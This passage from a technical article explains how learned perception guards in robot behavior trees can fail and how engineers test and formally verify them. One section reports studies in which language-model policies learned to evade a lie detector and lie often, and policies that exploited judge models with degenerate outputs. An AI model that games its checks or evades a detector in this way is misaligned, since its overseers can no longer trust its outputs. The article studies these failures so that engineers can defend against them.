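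Removing the penalty for time stopped in the safety branch would also reverse the choice, because route A would lose no points and route B would lose 2. But training would then no longer discourage busy aisles, and the robot might meet more people.

### Policies that move towards detector errors

No published experiment appears to have tested this effect in a behavior tree with a learned perception guard. The closest evidence on incentives comes from language models. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label responses for training. The detector is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations. A truthful response was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2.

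If the detector caught a share d of lies regardless of their content or wording, an average lie would be worth

2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This average is more than 1 only if d is below one third. A policy can beat the average by producing mainly the kinds of lies the detector misses, just as the robot's policy can choose the route with more misses.

Cundy and Gleave mostly trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. With GRPO, an algorithm in which the model learns from responses it generates itself, some policies evaded a lie detector and lied in more than 85% of responses. GRPO produced honest policies when the detector caught enough lies or when training strongly penalized departures from the original model. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, policies lied in less than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. These results fit the idea that a policy must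 explore to find a detector's errors, and a robot that learns by trial and error is more like the GRPO case.

The detector influenced the labels used to train a separate reward model, but it did not score the policy's responses during GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that a detector's errors can affect a policy even through an intermediate model, though this influence is less direct than that of a guard that stops the policy in real time.

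*Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark answers during reward training. It concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach what triggers it. In one case, a judge model tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, the policy found errors in a judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

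Random errors had milder effects in several of the studies. Moderate error rates often only slowed learning or lowered final performance, although some models collapsed. Models also do not always learn to exploit the verifier. Only two of eight did in one comparison without distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). These results suggest that a guard's misses are a bigger problem during training when they are concentrated in particular places or postures than when the same number are scattered at random.

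Research on robots gives less direct evidence. A latent safety filter overrides a robot's actions when a learned safety estimate indicates danger. Engineers train the filter inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model's training data contained no examples of a robot entering a failure region. When the simulated robot entered one, the model predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place. Filters trained on such predictions could fail to prevent even known failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also warns that optimistic predictions can delay a needed safety intervention. These safety estimates fail in unfamiliar situations, but that doesn't show that reward training led a policy towards their errors.

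The closest experiment with a behavior tree is by Rietz and colleagues, who used a simulated warehouse where the condition "Safe (from Forklift)" uses exact positions from the simulator. A learned feasibility estimator predicts which actions would eventually violate a condition, and the robot's controllers may use only the remaining actions. In 1,000 test episodes, the robot violated "Safe" in 37.7% with ordinary reward training, 43.5% with an added penalty for violations, and 19.3% with the estimator active during training. Because the penalty alone did not reduce violations, adding a collision penalty to the two-route example might work less well in practice than in the calculation. Rietz and colleagues did not examine whether estimator errors caused the remaining violations or whether the controllers had moved towards such errors.

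### Testing and retraining under the new policy

Testing a detector before training can fail to reveal the problem at all. If the robot used route A when engineers tested the guard, they would have measured a miss rate of 5%. Encounters after training are not exchangeable with the earlier ones, so a conformal threshold also loses its guarantee.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) offers a useful test design. It evaluates a hazard critic, a network that classifies actions as feasible or not, on the actions the trained policy carries out. It labels each step safe or unsafe according to the highest cost in the rest of the episode. One error it reports is the share of unsafe steps at which the critic classified the action as feasible, which corresponds to a permission guard's miss rate. Later actions also affect these labels,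 so a step can count as safe because the policy recovered from a mistake.

Even a small test of this kind would reveal the change in the warehouse robot. In 20 encounters under the trained policy, engineers could expect about eight misses instead of one. They would need a person or a separate sensor to identify the encounters.

Engineers can then retrain the detector on images from route B. Once it detects more than 75% of people there, route A again earns more reward on average. The policy may still find a third route where the detector has a different weakness, so engineers must test again after each round of policy training. Rietz and colleagues use a similar cycle, in which each new feasibility estimator learns from the data of all earlier controllers.

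Moon and Cohen's results give some support for collecting labels in the situations the learner reaches. In one variant, GPT-4.1-mini labelled situations that arose while the small network was partly in control. After reward training with λ = 0.1, agreement on the large FrozenLake grid was 87.0% with these labels, compared with 78.4% with labels from successful GPT-4.1-mini games. But success at picking up objects was lower, at 35.3% compared with 70.8%. Moon and Cohen attribute the variant's weaker results to the limited number of labels and to fewer successful examples. They also collected these labels before reward training, so the labels were not updated as reward changed the policy.

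Another option is to train the policy in simulation with a guard that uses the true state. The detection rate is then 100% on both routes, so the policy loses 10 points on route A and 12 on route B. It learns to take route A, and the real detector's 5% miss rate applies once the robot enters the warehouse. Any later training with the real detector could restore the incentive to take route B.

A policy can also perform worse when it operates with a different guard from the one used in training. When Rietz and colleagues applied their constraints only after ordinary reward training, task success fell from 78% to 44%, because the controllers had learned to rely on actions that the constraints prohibited. A policy trained with a perfect guard could have similar trouble with a real detector's false alarms. Engineers could add random false alarms to the simulation at the same rate on every route,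 which would prepare the policy for unnecessary stops without giving it a reason to prefer poorly monitored routes.

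## What a proof about the tree says about a learned condition

Tests estimate how often a guard fails. Some engineers also try to prove that a behavior tree always runs its safety branch when it should. They usually use a model checker, a program that examines every state that a simplified model of the tree and its surroundings can reach. If a required property fails anywhere, the model checker outputs a counterexample, which is a sequence of ticks that leads to the failure. For the warehouse robot, the property might be

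always ( person in the way ⟹ Stop is active ).

A safety argument that uses such a proof has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If every condition node returns the truth about the world, the robot is safe.
2. PersonNear? returns the truth about the world.
3. Therefore, the robot is safe.

Model checking establishes only premise 1. This is useful because a tree can be unsafe even with perfect conditions, as the drone that ignored its critical battery showed. But premise 2 requires g(o) = h(x) on every tick, so a single missed detection makes it false. The argument then doesn't support its conclusion, even if premise 1 is proven.

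### A sonar detector as a variable

Premise 2 is easy to miss because a detector usually enters the model as a single variable. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024) describes an underwater vehicle programmed to find and film pipelines. The object detector YOLOX looks for the pipeline in sonar images of the seabed. A check node reads the result, and if there is no detection, the tree makes the vehicle search. The researchers described the tree in BehaVerify's language, and BehaVerify translates it for the model checker nuXmv.

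The detector appears in the properties to be checked only as pipeLost, which is 0 or 1. One property requires that whenever the vehicle is neither surfacing nor keeping station, its tracking task is active and pipeLost is 0. Another requires pipeLost to be 1 then. As printed, both can hold only if the vehicle is always surfacing or keeping station, so Aubard and colleagues presumably meant them as alternatives.

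None of the properties connects pipeLost to a real pipeline. If sand covers the pipe, pipeLost may be 1 even when the vehicle is directly above the pipe. The model checker would return the same result whether the detector was perfect or useless. Missing the pipe mainly wastes survey time, since the vehicle's emergency branch depends on battery and restricted-zone warnings, not on pipeLost.

The same approach would be dangerous for the warehouse robot. An engineer might write the property as

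always ( personDetected = 1 ⟹ Stop is active ).

The alarm guard satisfies this property even if the detector never finds anyone. The property has to refer to the person, with a separate variable for the detector's output, and the engineer has to specify how the two are related.

### A guarantee that depends on its guard

Mathematical proofs about trees have the same dependence. Sprague and Ögren prove that a designer can add a learned controller to a tree without losing safety or the certainty of reaching the goal. Their tree has this form:

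`Sequence[ Fallback[ SafetyOK?, Emergency ], Fallback[ TimeOK?, ModelBased ], Learned ]`

The learned controller runs only while the state is safe and its time limit has not expired. After that, a conventional controller takes over. SafetyOK? is a permission guard, so its dangerous error is returning Success when the state is unsafe.

The safety guarantee has two main assumptions:

- A buffer zone surrounds the states in which SafetyOK? returns Success. If Emergency takes over in this zone, it keeps the system out of the unsafe region and brings it back.
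- The buffer is wider than the distance the system can move in one tick under any of the other controllers.

The system therefore cannot jump across the buffer, and Emergency takes control once the system enters it. When Emergency is not in control, the learned controller can choose any action without affecting the safety proof.

For the system to reach the goal, the conventional controller must also get it there in finite time from wherever Emergency hands back control, and Emergency must not keep interrupting the controller. In one version of the theorem, Emergency therefore uses hysteresis. It brings the system well inside the safe region before handing over, and takes control again only when the system leaves a larger region.

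Sprague and Ögren tested the tree on a simulated cart that swings a pendulum upright. SafetyOK? checks whether the cart is within a set distance of the centre, using its exact position. The combined tree needed a total control effort of 4.479 newton-seconds, compared with 3.734 for the neural network alone and 8.402 for the conventional controller. The guarantee required about 20% more effort than using the network alone.

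Suppose a classifier computes SafetyOK? from camera images. If the cart enters the buffer and the classifier wrongly returns Success, the tree keeps ticking Learned. The cart can move further out on every tick, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the classifier stays wrong. False alarms also threaten the guarantee that the system reaches the goal, because Emergency may interrupt the conventional controller so often that it never gets there.

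The designer can repair the proof if the camera system estimates the cart's position with an error of at most e. Emergency should then trigger when the estimated distance from the centre exceeds L + e, where L is the original limit. With this threshold, Emergency never triggers while the true distance is within L and always triggers once it exceeds L + 2e. The cart stays safe if Emergency works with the estimated position and can stop the cart from L + 2e before it reaches the unsafe region. A classifier that returns only yes or no gives no position estimate, so this repair does not apply to it.

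### Four ways to model perception

An engineer who wants to prove something about the warehouse robot can model PersonNear? in four ways.

| PersonNear? in the model | What a successful proof establishes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| always returns the truth | the tree responds correctly to correct conditions | leaves out detector errors |
| may return either status at any time | the robot is safe whatever the detector does | often impossible to prove |
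| returns the actual network's output | the robot is safe for every input in the model | needs few possible inputs and a model of how they arise |
| has a given error rate or bound | the robot is safe with a certain probability | depends on test data and assumptions about errors |

### Allowing any output

*BehaVerify* lets a designer leave a variable's next value open, and nuXmv then checks every possible value. If the model has one variable for the person and another, unrestricted variable for the detector, the desired property can fail in a single tick. In that tick, a person is in the way, the detector reports nobody, and the tree ticks Drive instead of Stop.

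This only confirms that the alarm guard depends on its detector, but the same method can also identify properties that don't depend on it. Suppose the robot also has the laser scanner described earlier, combined with the detector through a Fallback. The engineer assumes that the scanner is correct and makes no assumptions about the detector. The model checker can then prove that Stop is active whenever an object is in the scanner's zone, because the detector cannot cancel the scanner's alarm. If the two checks were mistakenly combined with a Sequence, the model checker would find a counterexample.

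The engineer can also limit which detector errors the proof allows. In the earlier trace, the robot moved 0.75 metres between detector results and needed 1.2 metres to stop. The first result after a person comes within 4 metres may arrive when the person is anywhere from 4 to about 3.25 metres away. In the worst case, the third result arrives at about 1.75 metres and the fourth at about 1 metre, which is too late. So if a single detection makes the robot stop and stay stopped, it stops in time as long as the detector never misses the same person three times in a row.

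This limit can replace premise 2. It is weaker than requiring a perfect detector, and engineers can test it on recorded encounters. The four consecutive misses in the trace would violate it.

### Including the actual network

Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, include neural networks in the verified model. In table mode, the software runs the network on every combination of inputs and stores the results in a lookup table. nuXmv then checks the tree together with the table. This method is exact for that network, but every input must be an integer from a limited range.

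Their main example is a drone that flies around obstacles on a grid. The network receives the coordinates of the drone and its target and chooses the next move. On a small grid, nuXmv took 0.07 seconds to check that a 300-neuron network never steered the drone into an obstacle, using a table of the network's outputs. It took 153 seconds when it had to calculate the outputs itself. On a larger grid with 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions, the obstacle check took about 29 seconds. Serbinowska and colleagues also tried to check that the drone always reaches its target, but they stopped after an hour without a result.

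*BehaVerify* reports a further test on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. Two networks, each with a layer of 1,000 neurons, selected the drone's moves. The table had 10,000 rows, one for each combination of positions. The first network was correct on all its training examples and the second on 99.95% of them. nuXmv proved that neither would fly the drone into an obstacle, but only the first was certain to get it to every goal outside the obstacles. The second could repeatedly select no movement, leaving the drone stuck.

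An error on one training example in 2,000 was therefore compatible with one property but not the other. A fixed network outputs the same move whenever it receives the same coordinates, so a single wrong output can stop the drone permanently.

These experiments are still far from verifying a person detector, because none of the networks processes images. The grid networks choose moves from integer coordinates. In another example, five networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system choose turns from distances, angles and speeds. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, so a table covering them all would need about 10^30 rows. *BehaVerify* can avoid the table by encoding a network's layers as formulas, but its reported experiments do not use this option.

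Only a toy example uses a network inside a condition. The network classifies integers as prime or not prime, and the condition returns Success if the network puts two numbers in the same class. If the network wrongly classifies 9 as prime, the condition returns Success for 9 and 7. Including the network in the model therefore makes the proof accurate about the network's outputs, but not about which numbers are prime. An engineer could fix this by adding the definition of a prime number to the property being proved, but "a person is in the way" has no comparable definition in terms of pixels.

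A proof would also need a model of which images the camera can produce in each situation. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* why such a model is hard to build. Physics-based sensor models omit complications such as stray lidar reflections. A neural network can learn to generate realistic images, but its accuracy is uncertain, and verification tools have difficulty handling individual pixels.

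Specialized tools can prove narrower facts about a network, such as local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change the output. Serbinowska and colleagues suggest proving facts about networks separately and giving only those facts to nuXmv, which could make larger networks manageable. However, if a detector misses a crouching worker in one image, local robustness at that image means it also misses the worker in every nearly identical image. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verified model properties are useful in practice only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

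### Using measured error rates

Engineers can instead leave the network out and describe its errors statistically. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, whose entry C(y, c) is the probability that the classifier labels an object of true class c as y.

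They use the matrix to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. For a car in state s and an object of class c,

P(s → s′) is the sum of C(y, c) over all labels y for which the controller moves the car from s to s′.

A model checker called Storm then calculates the probability that the car satisfies a given property.

In their example, a car must stop in cell 56 of a road if a pedestrian is on the pavement next to cell 57, and must otherwise keep going. The classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car slows down if the label is "pedestrian" or "object" and speeds up if it is "empty pavement". Its speed can change by only one cell per step.

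A car that starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10 has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. The label must therefore be "pedestrian" or "object" at the first nine steps and "pedestrian" at the tenth. The probability of this is

(12/15)^9 × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

With a classifier that recognizes pedestrians two-thirds of the time, the car stops correctly in only about 9% of cases. The paper prints this figure as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

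The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from step to step. If the label stayed the same throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly in 67% of cases. Persistent errors have the opposite effect on the warehouse robot, as the encounter calculations showed. Assuming independence can therefore make a system appear either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how the controller uses the labels. The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian stays in place.

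Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nothing was there. Maximizing precision or recall alone did not satisfy all the requirements.

Engineers can reverse this calculation to set a target for the detector. *Pacti* (2023) describes software that does this with contracts, which specify what each component assumes and guarantees. The software helps engineers derive limits on the detector's confusion matrix from a required probability for the whole system. For example, if the warehouse robot needs at least one detection in three results and may miss only 0.1% of people, each result may miss at most 10%, since 0.1^3 = 0.001. Like Pai's per-image limit for the No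 Entry signs, this limit is valid only if misses are independent.

### Using error bounds

For numerical estimates, such as the position of the cart in the pendulum example, engineers can bound the size of the error. If a proof shows that the system is safe whenever its perception errors stay within certain bounds, then

P(system is unsafe) ≤ P(errors exceed the bounds).

Waite and colleagues obtain such bounds with conformal prediction, the method used earlier to set cut-offs. In their view, perception errors depend on the system's state, for instance because images blur more at high speed.

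1. Record many runs of the system with the controller it will use.
2. Divide the possible states into M regions. In each region, take the largest perception error from each run.
3. Set a bound for each region that a new run will exceed with a probability of at most α/M. The chance that a new run exceeds any of the M bounds is then at most α.
4. Calculate all the states the system can reach if its errors stay within the bounds.

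The true state then stays within the calculated sets for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least this probability.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The controller had already passed verification with exact position and velocity, which corresponds to premise 1. A neural network then estimated the position from blurred images, while the controller still received the exact velocity. They recorded 4,000 runs and used half for calibration and half for testing.

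At α = 5%, the largest set of reachable states had a size of 0.115 with seven regions, 0.225 with an earlier method whose bounds depend on time, and 0.939 with a single bound for all states. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that the system avoids unsafe states. Using seven regions took longer, averaging about 5,200 seconds compared with about 1,000 for the earlier method. A related article, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), also reports tighter results than existing methods in two case studies.

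This guarantee, like a conformal cut-off, no longer holds if engineers retrain the policy in Drive. Waite and colleagues do not address data from other controllers or the step from simulation to real systems, and leave both to future work.

These bounds do not directly apply to a person detector, because a completely missed person has no position error to measure. An engineer could instead record the distance at which the detector first finds each person. After 99 recorded encounters, the detector has at least a 95% probability of first finding a new person at or beyond the fifth-shortest recorded distance. If that distance is 1.6 metres, and a proof shows that the robot always stops in time after a detection at 1.2 metres or more, the robot has at least a 95% probability of stopping in time for the new person.
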